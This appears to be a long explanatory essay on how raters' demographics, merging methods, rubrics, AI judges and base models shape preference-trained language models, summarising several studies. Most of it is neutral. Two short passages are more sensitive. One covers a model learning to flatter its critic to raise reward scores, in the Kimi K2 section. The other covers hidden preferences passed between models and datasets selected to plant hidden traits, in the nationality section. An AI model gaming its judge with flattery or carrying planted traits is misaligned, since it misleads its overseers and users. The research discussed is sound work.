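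The largest difference between the models is therefore about five percentage points. The differences between groups of people are also smaller than they look, because the percentages compare odds. If 40 per cent of women agreed that a reply was toxic, 18 per cent lower odds for men would mean that about 35 per cent of men agreed. If 40 per cent of White participants called a reply emotionally aware, about 49 per cent of Black participants would. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

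Chance is unlikely to explain most of these gaps in people's ratings. The team estimated 70 demographic effects, 14 on each scale, and seven were significant. All seven had p-values of about 0.01 or less, and chance alone would produce fewer than one result that strong on average.

Conservatives and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies, but the models trained on their ratings showed less of it, which is harder to explain. Generous rating alone doesn't explain it, because DPO uses only which reply got the higher rating, so a group that rated every reply one step higher would train the same model. The groups may have ranked some replies differently, or the generous raters may have given so many replies the same high rating that fewer pairs had one reply rated above the other.

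GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may also be closer to the judgments of liberal and White raters. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85 per cent of the time, but they checked only 50 replies.

All the replies people rated came from one model without safety training, Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Conservatives might have found some replies more emotionally aware because they agreed with what the replies said. The models the team trained were also much smaller than leading chatbots.

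Within each group, raters' agreement on toxicity, corrected for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on conservatives' ratings therefore learned from people who often disagreed with one another.

### The effect of merging the ratings

The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings made more difference than whose ratings they used. The table shows how much the models' toxicity scores fell as a result of training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

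| Method | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. The gap between these two methods was 0.084, more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's. A five-point scale also worked 22 per cent better than a choice between agreeing and disagreeing.

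Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that removing it by merging ratings weakens training. But the methods also changed the amount of training data. People disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the replies, so requiring unanimity would have left only about 260 of the 1,761. The two-option version also lost data because it dropped the neutral ratings.

Majority voting was also prone to ties, since about three raters judged each reply and could each choose a different one of the five possible ratings. The team broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than taking one rater's answer.

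Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also left only one rating per reply. The benefit may therefore have come more from using everyone's opinion than from preserving the disagreement.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

Most developers don't publish who rated what, so researchers have also looked for raters' opinions in finished models. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues turned the Pew Research Center's American opinion surveys into a test that compares a language model's answers with those of different groups. Models may refuse to answer, or answer differently when the wording changes, which complicates such tests.

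Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, avoids refusals by testing seven reward models, which give every possible answer a score. The study converts the scores for each survey question into shares:

share of answer A = exp(r_A) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

It then scores how closely these shares match a group's real answers, from zero for the greatest possible distance to one for a perfect match. Suppose a question asks whether a law is too strict, about right or too lenient. A group splits 50/30/20 and the reward model's shares are 20/30/50. To match the model, 30 per cent of the group would have to move two steps, from "too strict" to "too lenient", a distance of 0.6. The greatest possible distance is 2, so the score is 1 − 0.6/2, or 0.7.

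The overall match depended mainly on which reward model Elle tested. On a second dataset, PRISM, the match for all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. But the groups that matched best were largely the same from one reward model to another. In the American surveys, the average correlation between the models' group rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education, while people with more extreme political views tended to match poorly.

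This doesn't mean that Southerners rated the training data. If a reward model scores all the answers to a question about equally, the shares it gives them will be nearly even, and it will match any group whose members are evenly split. It will match groups with strong, shared views badly, even if nobody's politics influenced it. Some of the choices used to train these models also came from other AI models. For example, UltraRM, one of the seven, was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback.

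In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared nine reward models with people's actual choices between chatbot replies. Using PRISM's scores from about 1,500 people around the world, they counted how often each model preferred the same reply as the person. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

| Groups divided by | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
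|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger when there are more groups or the groups are smaller. Li and colleagues used ten religious categories, some of them probably very small in this sample, but only a few genders, so the figures for religion and gender are not directly comparable. Differences by location were statistically significant in eight of the nine models, although the test treated each person's many choices as independent.

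The researchers suggest that location matters because companies hire many raters in places where people speak English well and wages are low. They had no record of where the reward models' raters lived, so this is a guess.

Another of their tests only partly supports the guess. They had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with reward models. In their main results, answers written from American, European and Asian perspectives scored higher than those written from African ones. Li and colleagues attribute the Asian result to the number of raters in Asia, but companies have hired many raters in Africa too. The answers may also reflect GPT-4o's stereotypes more than what people in those places believe.

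Li and colleagues retrained a small Llama-based reward model to score the different groups' perspectives more equally. Its average agreement gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points, but its accuracy on a standard test of safety judgments also fell, from 92.7 to 87.5 per cent.

### Whether nationality leaks through neutral conversations

Raters might pass on their country's opinions even when the replies they judge aren't political. A Mexican rater comparing two packing lists says nothing about immigration, but a model could in principle learn habits of judgment that tend to accompany certain opinions. *Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback* tests this idea. The researchers selected about 600 pairs of replies from neutral PRISM conversations for each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico). They trained a separate copy of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B,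 on each country's choices, then compared its answers to international survey questions with those of people in all four countries.

All four models were closest to American and British opinion, with a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. The American and British models therefore matched their own countries slightly better than the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs, but four models with identical opinions would produce the same pattern. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

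The choices barely affected style either. The researchers measured 22 features of the American and British models' writing and found three reliable differences, when chance alone would produce about one. For example, the American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. A program trained to tell the two models' answers apart was right 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for always guessing "American".

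This is weak evidence that raters' nationality never affects what a model learns, because the experiment used only 600 pairs and a very small model. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen's existing biases could easily have hidden any small effect.

Hidden preferences can pass between AI models. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a language model a favourite animal, such as the elephant, and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers written by a small student model. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, training on the scores shifted the student's preferences towards that animal, although the lists never named an animal. The shifts were small. For example, a shift of 0.035 on the researchers' scale, which is within the range they found, changes the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7 per cent.

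The judge in those experiments was built on the same model as the student. When Kim and Choi used judges from a different model family, they detected no transfer. Human raters have even less in common with the student, so this result gives little reason to expect a rater's politics to reach the model through a choice between packing lists.

Selecting the data may be more effective. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* presents a way to choose parts of an ordinary preference dataset so that a model trained on them acquires hidden traits. But someone has to choose the pairs for that purpose, and a country's raters don't do that when they give their opinions.

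### How well demographics predict a rater's judgment

Even when two groups differ reliably, knowing which group a person belongs to may help very little in predicting their judgment. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of women and 35 per cent of men called a reply toxic. The best guess for any one rater, woman or man, is still "not toxic".

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of information help predict a rater's answers. They compared demographic details, examples of the rater's earlier answers, and a value profile, which is a short description of the rater's apparent values. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the best profiles after reading the earlier answers. A second language model then used each kind of information to predict answers it hadn't seen.

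The team measured a profile's benefit as the drop in the penalty −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer. If a profile raises that probability from 50 to 60 per cent, the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the profile supplies 0.18 units of useful information.

In the four largest datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the examples. Three of the four also included demographic details. These added little except in the survey of American opinions, where people's politics predicted their answers well and demographics did better than the profiles.

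The profiles also show what kinds of disagreement demographics miss. In DICES, a dataset about toxic chatbot conversations, the team sorted 160 raters into two groups by their profiles. One group tolerated offensive language and the other reacted strongly to it. This division alone kept about 60 per cent of the useful information and predicted ratings better than the raters' country did. When the researchers divided the raters into four groups instead, each had a similar demographic mix.

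Different profiles can also lead the model to predict opposite answers to a moral question. Asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the model gave "moral" a probability of 92 per cent for a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94 per cent for one that put the collective good first.

The comparison favours the profiles because they come from the same person's answers to similar questions. Someone's past ratings of offensive comments would be expected to predict their next rating better than their age does. The results are least certain for choices between chatbot replies, the task closest to ordinary preference training, because that dataset was small. Profiles also can't predict answers that a rater would change from one day to the next.

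Even so, the findings show that it is risky to treat a rater as representative of a demographic group. A company could hire equal numbers of men and women from 20 countries, and most of them could still have a high tolerance for insults.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model from a copy of a language model, so it already has tendencies from earlier training before it learns from any raters, even a perfectly representative group. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the Llama version to forms of "freedom".

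Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was a general pattern. They had each of ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 questions about the best or worst things. They then compared the scores for two groups of words that psychologists use, one for individual achievement and freedom ("agency") and one for relationships ("communion").

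For questions about the best things, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words, such as "freedom", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words, such as "love", lower. The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Llama-based models still included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3).

The researchers found the same difference in the language models from which the reward models were built. It appeared in the versions trained to follow instructions, which earlier raters may already have influenced, but also in the base versions, so the companies' different pretraining is a likely source.

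To test whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training but stopped closing after about a third of the run. In a second dataset, larger samples narrowed the gap further, and about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of it. That many pairs didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of the other two models.

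This inheritance means the base model can affect the finished chatbot in two ways. The reference model keeps the chatbot close to its earlier response tendencies, and the reward model can favour the same tendencies. Suppose the reference model answers "freedom" 60 per cent of the time and "love" 40 per cent, and raters have no preference. If the reward model has inherited a gap of 0.2 in favour of "freedom", training with β at 0.1 raises the odds of "freedom" over "love" from 1.5 to about 11. The chatbot would then answer "freedom" about 92 per cent of the time.

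One-word answers are an unusual test, however, because raters mostly compare full replies, and few ever choose between "love" and "freedom". Inherited leanings may survive most easily on questions the preference data hardly covers. Raters' choices could matter more on subjects they judge thousands of times, such as rudeness.

The base model also doesn't explain every difference between reward models. Li and colleagues tested two reward models built on the same Mistral model but trained on different preference data. The agreement gap between religious groups was 14.9 percentage points for one and 9.9 for the other. Ali and colleagues changed only whose ratings each starting model learned from, and they still found differences.

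Nobody has yet varied both the raters and the base model in one experiment and measured the results on the same scale, so we don't know which matters more in general. Current evidence does show that a model's values are not just its raters' values.

### When one choice judges both manner and morals

A rater often can't judge a reply's morals without also judging its style. Suppose someone has promised to help their brother move house but feels exhausted, and asks a chatbot whether they can cancel.

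> You gave your word, so you should go.

> You sound worn out. It's fine to cancel and get some rest.

A rater who finds the first reply cold may choose the second, even if they think the person should keep the promise. The recorded choice then rewards both a warmer tone and a more permissive view of promises. Someone who rejects the first reply as preachy may dislike being lectured, or may think tiredness is a good enough excuse.

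Ali and colleagues' definitions also combine the two kinds of judgment. They told participants that toxic language includes threats and attacks on groups, as well as rudeness and disrespect, which are partly matters of tone. When asked why women are "such a pain", the chatbot called them "a blessing and a gift to humanity" and praised them as caring and nurturing. The answer was polite but relied on another stereotype. Of the replies rated as emotionally aware, a third were also rated as stereotyped and a fifth as toxic.

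Training on ratings of either toxicity or emotional awareness changed both qualities. Models trained only on toxicity ratings improved by 0.068 on emotional awareness, nearly as much as the 0.083 gained by models trained on emotional awareness. Training on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity by about 0.146. GPT-4o-mini scored both qualities, so some of the overlap may come from its tendency to rate polite answers as emotionally aware.

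Descriptions of raters' values can also be partly about style. When Sorensen and colleagues grouped people by their choices between chatbot replies, one profile included "appreciates simplicity" and another included a liking for nuanced, comprehensive answers. A preference for nuance might reflect a taste in prose, a belief that moral questions are complicated, or both.

Developers can separate the effect of tone from that of moral content by testing all the combinations. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer the warm reply that permits cancelling to the blunt one that says to keep the promise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the replies' scores differ by 1.39, but that gap could come entirely from warmth. Suppose 70 per cent also prefer a warm reply that says to keep the promise to a blunt one that permits cancelling, which gives a gap of 0.85. If the effects of tone and permission add up,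 warmth is worth (1.39 + 0.85)/2, or 1.12, and permission is worth (1.39 − 0.85)/2, or 0.27.

Warmth matters about four times as much to these raters as permission to cancel. A reward model trained only on the first comparison cannot learn this. If a chatbot's warm drafts usually also permit what the user wants, ordinary preference data will contain few of the comparisons needed to tell the two apart.

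## When rubrics and AI judges replace the rater

A developer can train a model to write stories without asking people to compare drafts. People write a rubric listing what a good story should contain, and a language model, called an AI judge, scores thousands of drafts against it. Hiring raters with different tastes would then change little, because raters no longer compare the drafts. The model learns its taste from whoever wrote the rubric and from the judge that interprets it, including anything the judge learned from earlier raters.

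### Scoring against a rubric

Professionals draft many rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article that shares much of Dzieza's reporting, describes Katya's first project at Mercor. Several hundred people wrote requests that a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Elsewhere in the industry, some workers grade other people's rubrics, and some use rubrics to judge chatbots' replies.

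In training, the AI judge reads a request, a draft answer and the rubric, then scores the answer on each criterion. A program combines the scores into one reward for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a rubric for rain poems gives up to 5 points for a vivid image and up to 5 for a steady rhythm. The judge gives the rhymed poem 2 for its image and 5 for its rhythm, and the washing-line poem 5 and 1. The rhymed poem wins by 7 points to 6. If the rubric's author counts the image double, the washing-line poem wins by 11 to 9, although the judge's scores for image and rhythm haven't changed.

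A lead in points also doesn't correspond to any particular split among readers, whereas a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.85 means a 70/30 split among raters. With a small β, training could still turn a lead of seven points to six into a model that nearly always writes the rhymed poem, even if most readers preferred the other.

Professionals also have to put their taste into words. The advertisement for an expert in teenage humour required applicants to explain jokes clearly and logically, according to 凤凰网. Someone who loves the washing-line poem might write that a good poem leaves something unsaid, and the AI judge might then reward poems that are merely vague.

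Deadlines can reduce the expert's contribution too. One retail specialist had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to write requests that the model would fail at.

Experts can also arrive at different rubrics. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes an earlier rubric for fiction that the researchers Vaezi and Rezaei compiled from existing literature and had creative-writing professors review. Its nine elements included narrative voice, dialogue and plot. *Art or Artifice?* instead asked experts to write a rubric from scratch, so that existing ones would not influence them.

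Some recent systems have a language model write the rubric as well. *UniCreative* (2026) tells a model to act as a senior editor and devise five criteria for each request. For poems and slogans, the instructions suggest concise language, uniqueness, emotional or visual impact, and aesthetic appeal. *R2-Write* (2026) has a model choose six to eight criteria and tells it to emphasise creativity and appropriateness in creative tasks. *Writer-R1* (2026) tells the judge that applies the rubric to behave like "a rigorous academic reviewer".

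The researcher who wrote the instructions still has some influence in these systems. For example, asking for concise language favors the washing-line poem, which has 16 words, over the rhymed one, which has 28. But the model determines what counts as unique or appealing.

### Judging from written principles

The second route replaces the detailed rubric with a few general principles. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. The developer writes principles such as "choose the less harmful answer", then shows a language model a request, two answers and one of the principles. The model's probabilities for choosing each answer become the preference data. The rest of the training works as in RLHF. In Anthropic's original version, the AI compared answers for harm, while human raters still compared them for helpfulness.

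If the AI judge gives the rhymed rain poem a 90 per cent probability of being preferred, the reward model learns the same gap in score as it would from a 90/10 split among 100 people. But the judge's 90 per cent is one model's confidence, which could be high even when readers are evenly divided.

The person who writes a principle contributes more of their own taste when the wording is specific. A judge has almost nothing to decide when told to "choose the poem that rhymes", but must decide nearly everything when told to "choose the more moving poem".

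### How Kimi K2 judged its own writing

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, learned creative writing through a mix of these methods. Moonshot first used public and in-house preference datasets to train the model to judge answers. The model then wrote several answers to each request and compared them in pairs, using three kinds of rubric.

The core rubrics cover the assistant's general manner, favouring succinct and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. A second set forbids opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good, because a model can learn to raise its critic's scores with such remarks. Moonshot's staff wrote a third set for particular types of request.

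None of the core rubrics mentions imagery, plot or originality. The staff's rubrics may have covered these, but the critic could weigh most of the rules against its own "internal priors". A choice between the rain poems could therefore have depended heavily on the critic's taste, which came partly from the preference datasets. The people or AI models that made the choices in those datasets could still have influenced Kimi K2's poems.

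Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, hoping to improve its judgment on other tasks. That could plausibly help it detect a contradiction in a plot, but it's harder to see how getting better at mathematics would help it choose between flowers and washing.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is uncertain, because they penalise hedging and reward a single clear answer. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters also trust confident answers too much, but in Moonshot's case the bias comes from a written rule that the developer could change.

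Kimi K2 had a win rate of 85 per cent on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard test, but an AI judge decided those comparisons too. People voting on all kinds of requests ranked it fifth overall on a public comparison site.

Other developers give less detail about creative writing. Microsoft AI (2026) trained three specialist models for MAI-Thinking-1: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. None was specifically for creative writing. Microsoft still had people compare answers side by side to evaluate the model.

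### What written criteria miss

If people can't fully describe what they value in a story, a model that learns from a rubric will miss some of it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, covers 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments in seven fields: mathematics, software, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

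The researchers, most of them at Stanford, collected decisions that people had already made instead of hiring anyone to compare texts. The decisions come from three groups. Gatekeepers, such as academic conferences, accept or reject a text. Curators, such as magazine editors, pick a few winners from a large pool. Communities vote, cite or follow. Only about 16 million of the judgments are individual records, and most of the rest are totals of votes or other engagement.

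For each of 42 prediction tasks, such as guessing which stories got many upvotes, the team built three predictors.

1. The first uses only computer programs, which can count words or check whether software passes its tests.
2. The second adds written criteria that an AI judge scores. For stories, the most useful included "micro-tension keeps pages turning" and whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud.
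3. The third, the full model, also reads the text itself and learns directly from which texts succeeded, much as an ordinary reward model learns from raters' choices.

The team measured accuracy by the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of preference that written criteria capture is then

(accuracy with criteria − 0.5) / (accuracy of the full model − 0.5)

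For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from a prompt, the second predictor reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured 0.165/0.292, or about 57 per cent, of the full model's gain over 0.5, and missed 43 per cent. The table shows the share missed in each field.

| Field | Share of predictable preference that written criteria missed |
|---|---|
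| Creative writing and academic peer review | 34–39% |
| Humour | About 15% for votes on jokes |
| Software | At most 15% overall, 8–28% in individual tasks |
| Mathematics | At most 15% overall, 8–26% in individual tasks |
| Journalism, and law and policy | At most 15% overall |

The result for humour surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. The criteria that best predicted votes on jokes included misdirection and how likely people were to share the joke. It may therefore be reasonable to ask an expert to explain teenage humour logically.

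Written criteria missed more of what communities voted for than of what curators picked. For "best of" lists in creative writing, they missed nothing that the full model could predict. The gap, meaning what the full model could predict and the criteria couldn't, tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this to tacit knowledge, which is what people know but can't fully explain. A group can share a feeling for what works without anyone having written it down. But they don't claim to have shown that the gap consists of tacit knowledge.

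### Whether the gap is real

A gap would also appear if the team had missed some good criteria. They searched for criteria with four automatic methods and drew on a collection of more than 53,000 human-written ones. For the Reddit stories, increasing the number of criteria from eight to 144 raised accuracy only from 0.607 to 0.665.

They then estimated what a longer search could add, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen:

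value still missing ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is the accuracy gained in the last round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added 0.002 and 60 per cent of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most 0.003. The method assumes that searches generally find the most valuable criteria first, so a rare but very useful criterion could add more than this limit. For the Reddit stories, the estimated ceiling was 0.668.

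The researchers also improved the wording of the criteria, tried stronger judges and combined the scores in other ways, but none of this closed the gap.

The opposite danger is that the full model predicts success from something irrelevant, as happened in an early version of the software analysis. The full model scored 0.749 at predicting which code changes a project would accept, but predictions based only on each project's usual acceptance rate scored 0.794. A retrained model scored 0.584 on unfamiliar projects, and the team withdrew the original result.

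They therefore searched every dataset for such clues, including the time of posting, and balanced the data, deleted the clues or adjusted the scores. To test the search, they planted false clues, such as a footnote mark that appeared mostly on successful jokes, and the search found them all. For the Reddit stories, adjusting for 70 irrelevant features lowered the full model's accuracy by about 0.05 and put its projected limit at 0.73. Comparing that limit with the criteria's ceiling of 0.668 would reduce the missing share to about 27 per cent. A gap remains, but its size depends on how strictly one removes other explanations.

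Once the team controls for length and genre, it measures which stories people prefer among those of similar length and genre, so a taste for long stories no longer affects the result.

No statistical correction can make these votes represent readers in general. The order in which Reddit users see stories affects which ones they read, so a story posted early can collect votes that a better, later one never gets. Editors also select stories in their own ways. For Wigleaf's annual list of 50 very short stories, a guest editor chooses from another editor's longlist, so even the losing stories had pleased an expert. Another magazine in the data picked only 26 winners from about 2,000 serials. The full model may therefore have learned the habits of a forum or an editor along with what makes a story good.

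The rubrics may also have been weaker than they could be, since no expert wrote one for the study and the team used a general set of criteria for each task. A novelist writing a rubric for a specific request might capture some of what those criteria missed. When two people examined texts that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. It's much harder to tell a judge how to recognise these qualities than to name them.

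### When written criteria choose the winner

The gap affects which texts a system selects. The team looked at groups of stories by Reddit users in which some had succeeded and others hadn't. The full model's top pick was a successful story 6.1 percentage points more often than the criteria's top pick (95 per cent range 1.3 to 10.7). When the two picked different stories and one of them was the community's choice, the full model had picked it about three times in five.

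Spangher and colleagues also argue that the more a developer stresses written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference is lost. To test this, they had three language models write stories under six sets of instructions, added human stories written for the same prompts, and ranked all the stories with both predictors. On average across the tasks they tested this way, the full model's top-ranked text placed above about 70 per cent of the texts in the criteria-based ranking, while the top-ranked text under the criteria placed above only about 60 per cent in the full model's ranking.

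For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the full model favoured a first-person confession with no dialogue. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria gave more weight to escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the full model gave more to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison with real votes, because nobody asked people which of the generated stories they preferred, and the team didn't train a writing model on either predictor. The design also explains some of the difference. The full model can use the criteria's scores, so the stories it rates highest will tend to do well on the criteria, but those scores don't reflect anything that only the full model has learned. The result makes it plausible that training on rubrics would push fiction towards escalation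 and payoff, but a training experiment would have to confirm it.

### The taste of an AI judge

Two judges can apply the same rubric differently, so the judge's own taste matters too. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, with 115 people, using 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge and the people scored 11 qualities from 1 to 5 without being told who had written each story. The table shows four of the average scores.

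| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Llama, the AI judge, scored the AI stories significantly higher than the amateurs' stories on all 11 qualities, while human raters did so on only two, elaboration and authenticity. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but Llama hadn't written any of the stories. Its scores seem to favor prose typical of AI models in general, or perhaps just prose with fewer mistakes than an amateur's.

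The count of 11 against two overstates the difference between the judge and people. People also gave the AI stories slightly higher average scores on every quality except surprise. For creativity, the AI stories led by 0.11 among people and 0.10 with the judge. The judge's lead was statistically significant because its scores varied much less. On novelty, though, the judge gave the AI stories a lead of 0.70, compared with 0.15 among people.

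The human scores also have weaknesses. Each story received only about two ratings, and 105 of the 115 participants were native speakers of Italian. The stories were available in English and Italian, but Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones, so anyone who read them in Italian saw an AI model's wording. This could have hidden some of the differences in style.

For training, the high scores may be a bigger problem than the preference for AI stories, since training usually compares a model's drafts only with each other. Llama gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity, originality and four other qualities. If every draft gets a five, the model can't learn from the scores. Comparing drafts in pairs, as Kimi K2's critic did, avoids this problem.

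*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) is more optimistic about AI judges. Its researchers asked more than ten people with brainstorming experience to assess models' answers, and considered the AI's ratings robust. This check was also small, and the studies could easily have reached different conclusions because they used different judges, tasks and scales.

Post-training makes models' writing more predictable, and it might also teach them to prefer predictable writing when they act as judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage from the base model onwards. Each stage wrote stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured how surprising a story was by averaging −log P over its tokens, where P is the probability that another language model gave to the token that came next. They then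 fitted

chance of choosing story X = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story.

The trained models' stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising than the base model's for OLMo-2, and 24 to 25 per cent less for Zephyr. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, training raised their estimated preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. The data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

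This is good evidence that a model's writing can change much more than its judging, at least in small models. But each pair combined stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories would have been hard to distinguish from a preference for stories from later stages. A judge could also have preferred predictable prose before post-training, as OLMo-2's base model slightly did.

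When asked whether a story or a copy with its words in random order was "more creative", both base models usually chose the real story. OLMo-2's trained versions chose it only about half the time, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled copy in 87 per cent of pairs. The researchers think this version treated "creative" as meaning unusual, whether or not the text made sense. When asked which was better, every version chose the real story at least 88 per cent of the time.

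Even then, the judges were only 50 to 70 per cent accurate at noticing when a story answered a different prompt. When the criterion was "more creative", training also increased their preference for longer stories and for stories in a particular position. Larger judges may do better, but a developer who puts "creativity" in a rubric should at least check that the judge prefers a story to the same words shuffled.

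### The case for rubrics

The best argument for rubrics is that people can read them and disagree with them. A rater who clicks on the rhymed rain poem doesn't record a reason that others could dispute. But if a rubric awards points for a steady rhythm, a poet who objects can ask the developer to remove them. The developer can then rescore the same drafts and see which ones rank higher.

Rubrics also make it easy to keep different tastes apart. A developer could write one for greetings cards and another for a poetry magazine, instead of merging both groups' choices into one score. The results for jokes and "best of" lists suggest that rubrics can capture much of what people like. Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap for each task, relying on rubrics where it is small and considering whether to keep people involved where it is large.

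Outsiders can dispute a rubric only if they can see it. Moonshot published Kimi K2's core rubrics, but the professionals who write rubrics through Mercor work under confidentiality agreements. Even a published rubric doesn't show how the judge interprets it. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, the judge had to justify each score and quote a supporting passage, which readers can check. But the stated reason may not be what produced the score, so having several different judges apply the same rubric to the same drafts would be more informative. Where their rankings consistently differ, the judges are adding preferences that aren't in the rubric.

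## Documenting and widening the rater pool

Critics of how developers use raters usually want developers to publish more about their raters or recruit a wider range of them. Both are practical, since researchers drew up forms for describing raters years ago and several large projects have collected public views on how chatbots should answer. But most developers publish almost nothing about the raters behind their main models, and the projects dealt mainly with values rather than style or creativity.

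### What a record of the raters should contain

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Emily Bender and Batya Friedman asked researchers to publish a short description of the people behind each language dataset. The description covers raters' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. Bender and Friedman wanted the same details about whoever wrote the guidelines, whose taste can also affect the raters' choices.

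*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) is a longer questionnaire that covers a dataset from its purpose to its maintenance. Its brief questions about workers cover who collected the data (students or crowd workers, for example) and how much they earned. A team must also describe how it labelled and cleaned the data and say whether it kept the raw version, so it would have to disclose that it had discarded every minority vote.

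*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) covers raters in the most detail. Díaz and colleagues ask which parts of the task are subjective, what the exact instructions were, and whether some people's perspectives should count for more. They also ask how the team defined a good rating, whether it analysed disagreement, and how it turned the individual answers into the final label.

Suppose a company used these ideas to describe an imaginary dataset of 12,000 choices between short stories, three for each pair.

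| Line | Entry | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 60 raters in the United States and India. 18 read fiction every week. The ten busiest made half the choices. | A few people's taste may dominate the data. |
| Instructions | "Which story would you rather finish?", with a two-page guide that discourages clichés | The choices mix enjoyment with the guide. If the trained model avoids clichés, the raters' own taste may not be the reason. |
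| Time per item | Median of six minutes for two stories totalling 1,200 words | At 240 words a minute, a typical rater had time to read both stories once. |
| Pay | $24 an hour, including training | Raters did not lose money by reading slowly. |
| Agreement | Two raters agreed 62% of the time. Raters repeated 81% of their own choices a month later. | Some disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste. |
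| Exclusions | Four people removed for failing attention checks, five for often disagreeing with the company's editors | The remaining raters are probably closer to the editors' taste than the people the company first hired. |
| Merging rule | Every choice kept, with a random number for each rater | Other researchers can merge the choices differently and see what changes. |

The agreement line needs to show both how often two raters agree and how often one rater repeats their own earlier choice. If all the raters had the same chance of choosing the first story in a pair, the two rates would be about equal. Two raters agree much less often than one rater repeats a choice, so carelessness can't explain all the disagreement. Waiting a month before asking again helps, because raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

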